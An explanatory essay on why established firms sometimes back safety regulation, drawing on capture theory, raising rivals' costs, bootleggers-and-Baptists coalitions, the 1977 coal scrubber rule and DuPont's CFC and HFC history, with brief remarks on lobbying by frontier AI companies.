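# When established industries support safety regulation, and what this predicts about frontier AI companies

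## What counts as industry support for a safety rule, and what can a firm gain from it?

From the mid-1970s the American chemical company DuPont, the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), resisted limits on these gases, which were then used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In September 1986 it announced its support for an international treaty to restrict them. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) attributes this change partly to DuPont's commercial interests.

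Companies usually resist binding safety rules, meaning legal requirements with penalties, because complying costs money. Exceptions are common enough that economists, lawyers and political scientists have built theories to explain them. Those theories are now relevant to frontier AI companies (the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), which have backed some binding rules and opposed others. It helps to establish what a firm has done before asking why it supports a rule.

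### Four kinds of support

A firm can support a rule by asking for it or by endorsing a bill that others have written. The telephone company AT&T lobbied American states to regulate its own business, and according to *Theories of Economic Regulation* (Posner, 1974), it wanted to get rid of competing telephone companies. In 1980, DuPont broke with the chemical industry's trade association to back a version of the Superfund law, which made companies pay to clean up abandoned hazardous waste sites.

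Perhaps more often, a firm accepts that a law is coming and works on the details. In 1976 DuPont's chairman, Irving Shapiro, had a senior vice-president help Congress and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) draft the Toxic Substances Control Act, and later judged the result "a lot better" than the industry would have got by fighting to the end. A firm may also just stop fighting. European CFC producers reluctantly went along with DuPont's case for a worldwide limit on production, provided the limit left them some room to grow.

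One company can do several of these things at once. Around the time it endorsed Superfund, DuPont helped organize a trade association to resist the EPA's plan to extend CFC limits beyond spray cans. It was true in 1980 that DuPont supported environmental regulation, but knowing this would not have helped anyone predict what it would do about CFCs.

Public statements are weak evidence for a similar reason: they often omit the details that determine how much a rule would cost. In September 1986, DuPont circulated a statement backing a United Nations protocol to limit worldwide CFC emissions, but it gave no figure or date. The statement was consistent both with the complete phaseout within a decade that the EPA went on to push for and with the 20- to 30-year transition that, according to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont officials preferred.

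Lobbying over the text of a law is more informative, because the text settles who must comply, from when, and under what penalty. A firm that argues for a strict clause has to live with it if it wins. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) gives an early AI example. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, publicly held up the European Union's data protection law as a template for regulating AI. Google, Microsoft and others meanwhile pressed the EU to put its duties on "downstream" providers, the companies that build products on top of an AI model, and to spare the companies that make the models. Someone who had followed only the public remarks would have known that Google favored regulation and would have missed whom it wanted regulated. (Lobbying is harder to observe than speeches, of course. Much of it happens in private or through trade associations.)

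### Do industries get the rules they want?

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. Stigler reasoned that governments have a power to coerce that companies lack, and that an industry can use this power to get money, keep out new competitors, fix prices, or hold back substitutes for its product. Butter producers, for example, would like the state to suppress margarine.

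Stigler thought a cash subsidy was usually a worse choice for an industry than a barrier to entry, a cost or prohibition that keeps new firms out, because a subsidy attracts new firms and the old ones must then share it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not let in a single new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938. Voters put up with such rules because each voter has very little at stake in them, while each firm has a great deal at stake in a rule about its own industry. The firms therefore learn the details and reward helpful politicians, and most voters do neither.

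One of Stigler's tests concerned limits on the size and weight of trucks, which every American state had by the early 1930s. The limits protected the roads, but they also protected the railroads from competition. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on a truck that served a single railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds on one that served two or more, competing with the trains. Across the states, Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where the railroads' average haul was longer (trucks were weak competitors over long distances) and where more of the highways had good surfaces. Together these factors explained about half of the variation in the limits on four-wheel trucks and a quarter of it for six-wheel trucks. But a legislator who cared only about protecting the roads would also have considered their condition, so Stigler's data do not rule out the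 rival view that the limits served the public.

The rival public interest theory holds that governments regulate because the public demands a remedy for inefficient or unfair market practices. Posner objected that it does not explain how a public wish becomes a statute, and that it fits poorly with cases in which the regulated firms were among the law's supporters. The railroads, for example, backed the first Interstate Commerce Act, which restricted price discrimination, because price discrimination was undermining their cartels. Posner conceded that other groups had supported these laws too, and he was about as critical of the theory that industries take over their regulators. He asked why an industry strong enough to do that could not stop the legislature from creating the regulator in the first place.

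Such a takeover is usually called regulatory capture, meaning that a regulator or a law serves the regulated industry instead of the public. Readers associate the phrase with Stigler, but it appears nowhere in his 1971 article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Capture can happen without bribery. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, mention expertise that the regulator lacks, officials who move between agency and industry, and influence over the agenda. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, the companies know far more than the regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. This is a reason to examine AI laws closely, but it is not yet evidence about any particular law.

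Stigler's claim has not held up well as a general rule. *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022) collects essays on the theory's record. Cass Sunstein, who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, called the claim false as a generalization. One of his counterexamples is the 2014 requirement for rearview cameras in new cars, which carmakers strenuously opposed and officials expected to cost more than $600 million a year. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter noted that established drug companies fought the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962 even though they stood to gain the most from them.

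Carpenter also showed how an incumbent, a firm already established in a market, can profit from a rule that nobody designed to favor it. A drug regulator has more data on older companies and is therefore less uncertain about them, so even a neutral regulator will tend to decide in their favor. This means that a firm that gained from a rule did not necessarily ask for it.

In the same collection, the economist Sam Peltzman offers the repair that best fits these cases, which is to treat the creation of a rule and its operation as separate events. Industries often, perhaps usually, resist new regulation, but once it exists or looks certain, they do much to shape it. Susan Dudley, who held Sunstein's White House post before him, suggested that this may be why carmakers joined President Obama in 2009 in endorsing tighter fuel-economy standards, which fended off differing state rules and foreign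 competitors. If Peltzman is right, most industry support should come late and concern the details of a rule.

### How a costly rule can raise profits

Bruce Yandle, an economist who reviewed proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s, expected companies to welcome the removal of expensive rules. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he recalls his surprise at meeting industry representatives who feared that the reviewers would succeed.

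Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explained how such a fear can be rational. A rule that costs a firm money may cost its competitors more. Their model has one large firm and a fringe of small ones. The large firm can sell whatever customers want at the going price, less what the fringe supplies:

x = D(p) − S(p, a)

Here x is the large firm's sales, D is total demand at price p, S is the fringe's supply, and a is the strength of whatever raises costs, such as a mandatory product standard. When a rises, the fringe supplies less at any given price, so the large firm can charge more for the same quantity. It is sure to gain if the price it can get for its original output rises by more than its own average cost. It may gain even when that condition fails, because it can also change how much it sells. If customers would readily stop buying, the price barely rises and the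 firm has little to gain.

Salop and Scheffman, writing about antitrust law, compared raising rivals' costs with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells cheaply to ruin a competitor. Raising rivals' costs requires no period of losses and is profitable even if the rivals survive. Sometimes a firm can gain without its rivals suffering. In an industry that new firms cannot easily enter, and whose customers have nowhere else to go, a cost increase that falls on every firm equally can raise prices by more than it raises average costs.

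Whether an incumbent gains from a safety rule can depend on the rule's details. Suppose an incumbent sells 60 units at a margin of $3 each and earns $180, while four small rivals each sell 10 units and earn $10 in total. A new safety rule then costs every firm $60, whatever its size, for something like an annual inspection. Each rival would lose $50 by staying, so all four leave. If their customers switch to the incumbent and the price doesn't change, the incumbent sells 100 units and earns $300, or $240 after the compliance cost, so it supports the rule. If the legislature exempts small firms, the rivals stay and the incumbent earns only $120 after the compliance cost, so it opposes the rule.

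| Rule | The four rivals | Incumbent's sales | Incumbent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | stay | 60 units | $180 |
| $60 for every firm | leave | 100 units | $240 |
| $60, small firms exempt | stay | 60 units | $120 |
| $5 for every firm | stay | 60 units | $175 |
| $130 for every firm | leave | 100 units | $170 |

The last two rows vary the cost. With these numbers, the incumbent opposes a very cheap rule, which drives no competitors out, and a very expensive one, which costs more than the extra customers bring in. It gains only when the cost per firm is between $10 and $120. So an incumbent that fights a light rule and then backs a heavier one may be acting consistently.

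The exemption row matters because small firms tend to do better in politics than in the market. Stigler noticed this in the American oil import quotas of 1959, which gave the smallest refineries a quota equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 percent. Legislators who favor small firms in this way can eliminate the gain a large firm hoped for.

This arithmetic doesn't include whether the rule makes anyone safer. The table would look the same for an inspection that saves a thousand lives and for one that saves none. Sunstein gives the example of companies that already provide some protection and want the law to impose it on competitors who undersell them. Their motive is plain, but the rule might still be a good one, and finding out requires counting its costs and benefits. A rule that an executive sincerely believes in needs the same assessment, because sincere people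 can also support bad rules.

### Compared with what?

The incumbent in the table was choosing between a rule and no rule, but by the time a company takes a position, having no rule may no longer be possible.

Suppose a firm earns $180 with no rule, $150 under a mild rule and $60 under a strict one. If the only alternative to the mild rule is no rule, the firm opposes it because it would lose $30. Now suppose that if the mild rule fails, the strict one passes with probability p, and otherwise nothing passes. Without the mild rule, the firm can then expect to earn 60p + 180(1 − p), or 180 − 120p. That is less than $150 if p is greater than 0.25, in which case the firm supports the mild rule.

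In tactical acceptance, a firm supports a rule it would rather not have, because a worse one looks likely. This can look like a change of heart, but the firm may not have changed its mind about the danger. DuPont's position in 1987 was partly tactical. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, its officials favored the Montreal Protocol, which negotiators had weakened, over stricter domestic regulation with a faster phaseout.

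The threshold of 0.25 applies only if the strict rule does not follow the mild one, and firms often fear that it will. If the strict rule follows with probability q, the firm supports the mild rule only when p > 0.25 + 0.75q. With q at 0.2, the threat must exceed 40 percent. A legislature that can credibly promise to stop at the mild rule will therefore win industry support more easily.

Firms have reasons to back a rule besides hurting small rivals and avoiding something worse. Some are allied with campaigners who want the same rule on moral grounds, the pairing that gave Yandle's article its title. A company that owns a safer substitute can gain a market when the government restricts the older product. Large firms can spread a fixed compliance cost over more sales. An industry that faces ruinous lawsuits may accept regulation if it comes with a liability shield, a law that limits the damages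 a firm can owe. When individual states begin to legislate, firms become more interested in a single national law that displaces the state laws (preemption). Where buyers are afraid of a product, an official safety certificate can bring them back. Firms that already obey strict rules at home want their foreign competitors to obey them too. Within a single industry, a rule may give an incumbent that already complies an advantage over one that has to rebuild its factory.

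## How do moral campaigners and profit-seeking firms end up on the same side?

A legislator can't easily defend a safety rule by saying it will raise one company's profits. Yandle's article offered an explanation of how such rules pass anyway, using the example of American state laws that banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists, whose Protestant denomination frowns on drinking, campaigned for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them too, because the laws shut down their legal competitors one day a week.

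In Yandle's account, the regulators were also content because such a law is easy to administer. He had come to think that regulators try to minimize their own costs, which differ from the costs to society. A simple rule that applies to everyone is easier to enforce and leaves them fewer decisions to get wrong. Legislators are also likely to be unhappy with a regulator who neglects the industries and workers in their districts. A rule that looks like an economic mistake may therefore suit everyone who helped make it.

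Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) is more explicit about what each side contributes. The Baptists supply a public justification, and the much less visible bootleggers spend some of their expected profits on politics. A politician who votes for the rule can then please both voters and donors. Yandle argued that lasting social regulation needs both moral appeals and money.

The two groups don't have to meet. A sermon against Sunday drinking helps the bootlegger even if the preacher has never heard of him. Lee, in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*, describes the alliance as often implicit and only sometimes explicit. The campaigners can also keep helping after the law passes by watching for violations. The local congregation may well call the police about a bar that opens on a Sunday, which a bootlegger is in no position to do.

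The two groups can want different forms of the rule. Yandle pointed out that Baptists might support a ban on Sunday drinking, but bootleggers would not, since it would restrict their own customers. A firm that holds the patent on a pollution control would prefer a rule that makes everyone use it to one that sets a pollution limit and lets each competitor find the cheapest way to comply. Likewise, the owner of an old factory gains from strict standards that apply only to new ones. Yandle treated both kinds of provision as clues that bootleggers and Baptists were involved. Later writers have applied his model to the ozone treaty, fishing sanctions and AI companies. Yandle thought the best illustration was an American rule about coal.

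### The scrubber rule

Burning coal releases sulfur dioxide, which contributes to acid rain, and the amount depends heavily on the type of coal. According to Thomasian's *The Clean Air Act, the Electric Utilities, and the Coal Market* (1982), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, a 500-megawatt power plant without controls could emit about 92,000 tons a year burning high-sulfur coal and about 7,700 tons burning low-sulfur coal.

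In 1971 the EPA limited new coal-fired plants to 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million BTUs (a measure of heat) and let electric utilities choose how to meet the limit. A utility could burn high-sulfur coal and install scrubbers, which remove the gas from the smoke chemically, or it could buy low-sulfur coal, much of it from the West. Most chose low-sulfur coal. Portney recounts in *How Not to Create a Job* that the United Mine Workers, most of whose members worked in the East, and members of Congress from Ohio and West Virginia noticed this.

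Requiring a scrubber on every new plant would solve their problem. Suppose that, for the same amount of heat, a midwestern utility pays $30 for local high-sulfur coal or $36 for western low-sulfur coal, and that scrubbing costs $15. Under a simple limit on emissions, the utility buys western coal for $36, because local coal and a scrubber would cost $45. If it has to install the scrubber anyway, western coal brings the total to $51, so it buys local. But the extra expense may not make the air any cleaner. A scrubber that removed 90 percent of the sulfur dioxide from Thomasian's high-sulfur plant would leave about 9,200 tons a year, more than the low-sulfur plant emits without a scrubber.

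Environmental groups had their own reasons to want scrubbers. Utilities had proposed to deal with pollution from existing plants by building taller chimneys, which spread it over a wider area, and by cutting emissions only when the weather trapped them near the ground, which regulators would have struggled to monitor. The head of American Electric Power, the country's largest privately owned utility, also ran a $3.5 million advertising campaign against scrubbers. Environmental Law Reporter's *Tall Stacks Versus Scrubbers* described the campaign in the mid-1970s as strident and sometimes misleading. After years of this, a device that every plant would have to install was attractive. Scrubbers would also protect clean air in the West by further reducing emissions from plants that would burn low-sulfur coal anyway. In July 1977 the EPA made a public health argument for scrubbers, calling them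 the best protection against the pollution that would follow from President Carter's plan to switch power plants from oil to coal.

The best-known account of what happened next is Ackerman and Hassler's *Clean Coal/Dirty Air*, a 1981 book by two legal scholars. Congress had to decide whether to lower the 1.2-pound ceiling and whether to require plants to scrub their emissions whatever coal they burned. *The Clean Air Act*, a summary in the magazine *Regulation* of the article the book was based on, describes how the two groups lined up on the four possible combinations of these choices.

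| Rule for new plants | Eastern coal interests | Environmental groups |
|---|---|---|
| Low ceiling, scrubbers required | opposed | first choice |
| Low ceiling, scrubbers optional | opposed | opposed |
| High ceiling, scrubbers optional | opposed | opposed |
| High ceiling, scrubbers required | supported | supported |

Utilities helped to kill the first option, which was the most expensive. The fourth was the only one that both eastern coal and the environmentalists would support. This was an open alliance: the mine workers' union lobbied alongside the National Clean Air Coalition, and a Sierra Club spokesman complained that eastern high-sulfur coal was "having a hard time getting a market." (It is an odd thing for an environmentalist to regret.)

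Yandle simplified a little when he wrote that the 1977 statute required scrubbers. Congress called for "technological" controls and a percentage reduction in emissions, and the coalition filled the committee report with pleas for eastern coal. In June 1979, the EPA set the percentages. It kept the 1.2-pound ceiling and required new plants to remove 90 percent of their sulfur dioxide, or 70 percent if that brought their emissions below 0.6 pounds.

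### What a cheaper rule would have looked like

Some EPA officials had preferred to lower the ceiling from 1.2 to 0.55 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million BTUs and let utilities choose their own mix of cleaner coal and scrubbing. Environmental groups considered the lower ceiling a victory when it came up in 1979, although they also wanted full scrubbing in the West. Eastern coal producers joined the utilities in opposing it because scrubbing alone would not bring typical midwestern coal under the limit. That coal could produce 6.6 pounds, and a scrubber that removed 90 percent would leave 0.66. Environmental groups and eastern coal producers had been allies on requiring scrubbers, but they split over how much sulfur a plant could emit.

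Another option was to let a new plant exceed its limit if an old plant nearby made an equal cut. Thomasian estimated that this would achieve the same total emissions in 2000 as the scrubber rule, but would cost $550 rather than $2,411 for each ton removed beyond what the 1971 standard achieved. Portney used the same study to calculate that the scrubber rule would protect 10,603 mining jobs at about $320,000 per job per year, more than twelve times what a miner could expect to earn. However, the savings from trading would last only while the old plants kept running, and the new plants would be dirtier than under the scrubber rule.

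In *Comment on Beyond the New Deal*, Smith and Randle (1981) defended the rule by pointing out that Ackerman and Hassler's figures came from a 1978 proposal for 90 percent scrubbing everywhere, not from the final rule. Smith worked at the EPA and Randle used to, but they were writing in a private capacity. They argued that, according to the agency's modeling, the final rule would cost about the same as the low-ceiling option, and the difference in emissions was within the model's margin of error. Compared with the 1971 standard, the final rule would reduce emissions in 1995 by 14 percent nationally and by 3 percent in the Midwest. The midwestern figure depended on dry scrubbing, a new and cheaper technology, costing as little as the EPA expected. Their reply seriously weakens the claim that the final rule made the air worse. It does less to weaken the claim that the rule was wasteful, because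 Thomasian's estimate, published a year later, was for the final rule and compared it with trading, which Smith and Randle dismissed as a slogan.

The eastern coal industry gained less from the scrubber rule than the political effort might suggest. Western coal was cheaper to mine, and the rule could only slow its growth. Utilities shipped 22 million tons of western coal east in 1979. Thomasian projected that they would ship 127 million tons in 2000 under the rule, compared with 151 million under the 1971 standard.

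When a 1990 law let utilities choose how to cut emissions from their existing plants, they planned scrubbers at only about 10 percent of the affected units, according to EIA's *Electric Utility Phase I Acid Rain Compliance Strategies*. The units with scrubbers would still provide a large share of the total reduction, so scrubbers were evidently worth buying in some places, and the case against the 1979 rule is that it required them everywhere.

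### Can the model be wrong?

Examples of Yandle's model are easy to find, but the model is hard to test. Price and Yandle (1987), in *Labor markets and sunday closing laws*, tried to predict statistically which American states had Sunday closing laws in 1970 and in 1984. States with more union members were more likely to have them, though this effect had weakened by 1984. States where more women had jobs were less likely to have them, and this effect had grown. Presumably, unions wanted Sundays off and working women wanted to be able to shop that day.

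This is decent evidence that practical interests affected laws with a religious justification. It is weaker evidence for the bootleggers and Baptists theory, since neither result concerns a firm that profits when its competitors are closed. A direct test would compare states by how many Baptists and bootleggers they have. If lasting rules need both groups, states with many of both should have the law, and states with many of only one should mostly lack it.

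Without a test of that kind, an analyst can make the model fit nearly any outcome by assigning the roles afterwards. Yandle remarked in 1999 that once someone has explained the theory, bootleggers and Baptists turn up "everywhere." He meant this as a point in its favor, but bootleggers are easy to find because almost every rule increases somebody's sales. Even for the rearview camera rule that carmakers fought, an analyst could name the camera manufacturers as the bootleggers. The roles are flexible too. In discussing the Kyoto protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, Yandle casts corn growers and government officials as Baptists and the European Union as a bootlegger.

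The strong version of the theory does rule out one thing, lasting social regulation that only one of the groups wants. Lee thinks there are counterexamples. Many American states forbid "price gouging," or charging very high prices after a disaster. Local merchants might welcome a law that discourages outside sellers, but it also holds down their own prices, so they probably lose overall. Lee argues that voters detest price gougers and politicians know it, so these laws can pass without bootleggers or even an organized group of Baptists. If this is right, the strong version is testable and false. A weaker version, that such coalitions are common and influence the details of rules, could still hold, but it has to be shown case by case.

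A firm's gain from a regulation is not enough to show that the firm helped bring it about. In the early 1990s, court decisions and regulations to protect the northern spotted owl closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers. Lumber prices soared, and the timber company Weyerhaeuser, which had restricted logging on only 320,000 acres of its own land, reported an 81 percent rise in quarterly earnings. Yandle adds that the company paid biologists to look for owl habitat on land it did not own. This suggests that Weyerhaeuser knew it would benefit from the restrictions, but they might well have been imposed without its efforts.

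The scrubber case is better documented, and even there the coal industry did not start the campaign. Ackerman and Hassler trace the demand for universal scrubbing to a Navajo community's lawsuit over power plants in the Southwest, and then to congressional staff who wanted to protect clean air in the West. Eastern coal interests joined later. They probably had more influence on the high emissions ceiling, which they needed and the environmentalists did not, than on the scrubber requirement.

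The fact that a firm profits from a rule also doesn't show whether the public gained. Bootleggers had a disreputable interest in Sunday closing laws, but the Baptists may have been right to support them. A study by the economists Jonathan Gruber and Daniel Hungerman found that when states repealed such laws, church attendance and donations fell, and drinking and drug use rose among people who had been religious (MIT News, 2008).

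In a particular case, it is evidence against the model if the firm that profited did no lobbying, or if places without such a firm adopted the same rule in the same form. The most useful evidence is how a firm responds to an alternative that would serve the campaigners' purpose equally well but the firm's purpose less well. Eastern coal producers faced such an alternative in the 0.55-pound ceiling, and they would be difficult to call bootleggers if they had supported it. Few organizations state their conditions as openly as the mine workers' union did in the early 2000s. In *Testimony of Cecil E. Roberts, President*, its leader told Congress that the union supported further cuts in sulfur dioxide, provided that their design preserved coal miners' jobs.

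## When do firms that own the safer substitute back a ban?

DuPont opposed limits on CFCs for twelve years before it asked for them in 1986. For much of that time, its chemists knew which compounds might replace CFCs, so having a possible substitute in the laboratory was not enough to make the company support a ban.

### DuPont's change of position

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, proposed that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. DuPont, which had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs, joined other chemical companies in putting $3–5 million into research and asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results. DuPont warned that industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed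 200,000 people. It also pledged to stop production if credible research found a significant threat to health or the environment.

In 1975 Johnson Wax announced it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans. Other consumer brands followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The United States then banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. Most European governments did not, and European producers kept selling. According to an estimate given by Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont and the other American producers lost 20 percent of the world market because of the ban. The ban also left them with more factories than they needed, so they could not raise prices, which stayed flat in real terms for more than a decade.

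DuPont had no substitute to sell when it lost CFC sales. Some brands switched to pump sprays or roll-on deodorants, and the market changed too quickly for DuPont to introduce a less harmful propellant. A ban only loses sales for a producer that has no substitute ready.

Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* reports that DuPont spent about $70 million looking for CFC substitutes in the second half of the 1970s. By 1980 it had found several compounds that seemed safe and could replace CFCs in some uses, but they cost more to make, and no customer would pay extra while CFCs were legal. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete." In the early 1980s the National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of ozone loss to 2–4 percent, the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules, and DuPont stopped funding the program.

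British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Nobody had predicted a loss that large or that fast, and researchers did not yet agree on the cause, but the politics changed at once. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began to calculate how growing CFC production would affect the ozone layer. They found significant losses in almost every scenario. Steed also thought strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first. Senior managers accepted a recommendation to hold world production at its existing level, and in September DuPont announced its support for a treaty.

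Even under a freeze on production, manufacturers would not design new refrigerators around a coolant that might run short. DuPont understood that a worldwide cap would push customers toward alternatives, and it expected these to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of the two main CFCs. The alternatives would need difficult chemistry and factories costing hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies could make them. Margins would therefore be better than on the CFCs, which were bulk commodities on which large buyers demanded discounts.

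Buyers could absorb such prices because a refrigerator contains very little coolant. If a $500 refrigerator holds $2 worth of CFCs and the replacement costs ten times as much, the refrigerator's price rises to $518, an increase of less than 4 percent. But no manufacturer would volunteer to pay $20 for coolant its competitors could get for $2. Substitutes would have a market only if governments created one, and they had to do so everywhere, because DuPont had already seen what happened when only the United States acted.

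### Did DuPont have a finished substitute?

In a popular, more cynical version of this story, DuPont's patents on CFCs were running out and it had a replacement ready, so it helped outlaw its own product to make everyone buy the new one. European producers suspected a technical breakthrough at the time.

The claim that expiring patents influenced DuPont is weak. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont officials denied it. A company's denial isn't strong evidence, but the dates support it. General Motors' laboratories developed CFCs in the 1920s, and American patents then lasted 17 years, so patents on the original compounds would have expired by about 1950. Patents on later manufacturing processes might have lasted into the 1980s, but by then DuPont had been competing with other CFC producers for decades.

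DuPont had worked on substitutes for CFCs, and *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) uses patent records to test the claim that it had a finished one. The study counts American patents, by application date, that mention any of the 14 molecules experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. There were few such patents before 1987, when governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limited CFCs. The number rose steeply afterwards.

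Patenting might have risen anyway, so Dugoua compared the CFC substitutes with 28 industrial chemicals that have nothing to do with ozone. These came from the United States' list of hazardous air pollutants, which includes benzene and formaldehyde, and were chosen because their patent counts had followed the most similar trend before 1987. If general conditions in the chemical industry had caused the rise, patents on these chemicals should have risen too. Between 1988 and 1992, the average CFC substitute gained about 21 more patents a year than the comparison group, an increase of almost 400 percent over the pre-treaty average of 5.4 a year.

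This estimate counts a patent once for each molecule it mentions, and 40 percent of the patents mention more than one. Dugoua therefore also treated the 14 substitutes as a single group and counted each patent once. Dugoua compared the group with a synthetic control, a weighted blend of other chemicals chosen to match the group's record up to 1985. This gave 84 extra patents a year, an increase of about 135 percent. When Dugoua ran the same procedure on each of the comparison chemicals, as if the treaty had applied to them, few showed a rise as large.

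The timing of the increase in patenting matters more than its size for judging whether companies already had substitutes when the treaty was signed in September 1987. A company with a finished substitute would have had a strong reason to patent it immediately, because competitors were working on the same molecules and the first to file would get the patent. Applications should therefore have jumped within months. Dugoua's monthly counts show a gradual increase instead, which becomes statistically significant in 1989. Most of DuPont's patents also date from after 1989.

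It would also have been hard to finish the work in secret. Chemists had known about these compounds since the 1930s, but nobody knew whether they were toxic over long periods, how to make them cheaply in bulk, or how they behaved in real equipment. A chemical company needs its customers' help to find that out. In 1986 DuPont announced fairly openly that suitable alternatives existed for some uses and that, with the right incentives, it could introduce them in volume in about five years.

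Patent counts are a crude measure. A patent on an asthma inhaler propelled by one of the new gases counts as much as one on a refrigerant, and some of the most frequently cited patents in the study are for such inhalers. The estimates also reflect everything that followed the treaty, including its stricter amendments and American legislation in 1990. They do not rule out a smaller advantage. Within weeks of the signing, DuPont and its American competitor Allied applied for patents that other inventors later cited heavily, so both probably had a lead in some technologies.

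This leaves a less dramatic explanation, in which DuPont expected to be better than its competitors at developing substitutes. It had the early research, which it revived in 1986, and it could outspend nearly everyone, committing over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. It was making a bet, and a fairly safe one, because CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue. (For the same reason, DuPont's share price can't reveal whether investors thought the treaty would pay.)

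### What the bet paid

In March 1988 a scientific panel organized by NASA reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. Within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. One of its managers told Congress that nobody had discussed the effect on the business that week. This may well be true, since the company had already chosen its commercial direction in 1986.

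The treaty cut production and consumption of CFCs by more than 80 percent within a decade. DuPont's gains were less certain, because many customers avoided its substitutes. Electronics companies had used a CFC to clean circuit boards, a use the chemical industry expected to be the hardest to replace. They switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning, and world consumption of that CFC fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. European spray can makers switched to hydrocarbons, which were cheaper than anything DuPont offered. In Germany, Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt manufacturer to build refrigerators cooled by hydrocarbons, and by 1996 such refrigerators had 90 percent of the household market.

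New competitors arrived too. Dugoua found that 566 firms patented on CFC substitutes after 1987, and 87 percent of them had never done so before. Congress also put a windfall tax on CFCs, which took part of what producers would have earned as the gases became scarce.

DuPont had hoped to meet up to 40 percent of the former demand for CFCs with HCFCs, related gases that do less damage to ozone. When environmental groups proposed banning many of these too, DuPont argued that they were necessary for the transition and that even the threat of regulation would discourage investment. In 1991, around the time it accepted limits on the most harmful HCFCs, DuPont was urging the EPA to phase out CFCs faster. A company that supports a ban because it sells the substitute can be expected to oppose a later ban that covers the substitute too early.

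### The substitute becomes the target

DuPont's longer-term replacements were HFCs, which contain no chlorine and do not deplete the ozone layer, but are greenhouse gases hundreds to thousands of times as strong as carbon dioxide. By the 2010s the chemical industry had newer refrigerants with much less effect on the climate. The leading American suppliers were Honeywell and Chemours, which DuPont spun off in 2015 with its refrigerant business.

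That year the EPA banned certain uses of HFCs under a law written to protect the ozone layer. Mexichem and Arkema, which made the older HFCs, sued. Honeywell and Chemours joined the case on the government's side. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that the law let the EPA make companies replace chemicals that deplete ozone, but not HFCs, which don't. Honeywell and Chemours asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and in 2018 it refused.

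The two companies did better in Congress. They backed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act of 2020, which cuts the production and consumption of HFCs by 85 percent by 2036. They also supported the Kigali Amendment, a 2016 addition to the Montreal Protocol that phases down HFCs worldwide. The Senate approved it 69 to 27 in 2022. *EPA's HFC delay tests Trump's made in America agenda* (Chemnick, 2026) attributes the unusual bipartisan support partly to the factories that makers of alternative coolants have all over the country.

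This support did not extend to every restriction on HFCs. In 2023 the EPA used the AIM Act to restrict HFCs in about 40 kinds of equipment and products, and Chemours challenged the rule in court, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Hydrofluorocarbons and the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*.

### How industry answered the rollback

The Trump administration proposed relaxing the 2023 rule in October 2025 and did so in May 2026. Regulators rate a refrigerant by its global warming potential, the warming it causes compared with the same mass of carbon dioxide. The 2023 rule would have limited refrigerants in new supermarket systems to a rating of 150 or 300, depending on the system. EPA's *Final Rule* (2026) allows ratings up to 1,400 until 2032. It also gives cold-storage warehouses a looser limit until then, and lets contractors install older air conditioners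 until stocks run out. The agency estimated the savings at $976 million through 2050. A few days later, it proposed exempting refrigerated trucks and shipping containers from rules on repairing leaks.

Part of the industry welcomed the cheaper compliance. Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Finalizes Targeted Relief from HFC Technology Transitions Rule* notes that several industry groups had asked for relief or sued to get it. But many manufacturers were angry. HillPhoenix, which makes supermarket refrigerators that run on carbon dioxide, had tripled its workforce at a Georgia factory to be ready for the original deadlines. Lennox told the EPA that a delay would lead to cancelled orders and leave it with materials it could not use. Solstice Advanced Materials, which took over Honeywell's refrigerants business in a spin-off, asked for shorter extensions to protect companies' existing investments.

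In June 2026, the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy and the main association of equipment manufacturers sued the EPA to keep the limits on HFCs. DuPont had helped set up the alliance, under an earlier name, in 1980 to fight limits on CFCs. John Hurst, who directs the alliance, complained that the EPA was rewarding companies that had not invested and punishing those that had. In August, the two groups asked the court for a schedule that would allow arguments by December (Cheuk 2026, *Industry groups ask DC Circuit to fast-track lawsuit over HFC rollback*).

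DuPont wanted a rule in 1986 so that it could start selling a substitute. The refrigerator makers were in a slightly different position, because they had already rebuilt their factories for a rule the government had promised and could not recover the money without it. Once firms have spent enough on complying, they may defend a rule they would not have asked for.

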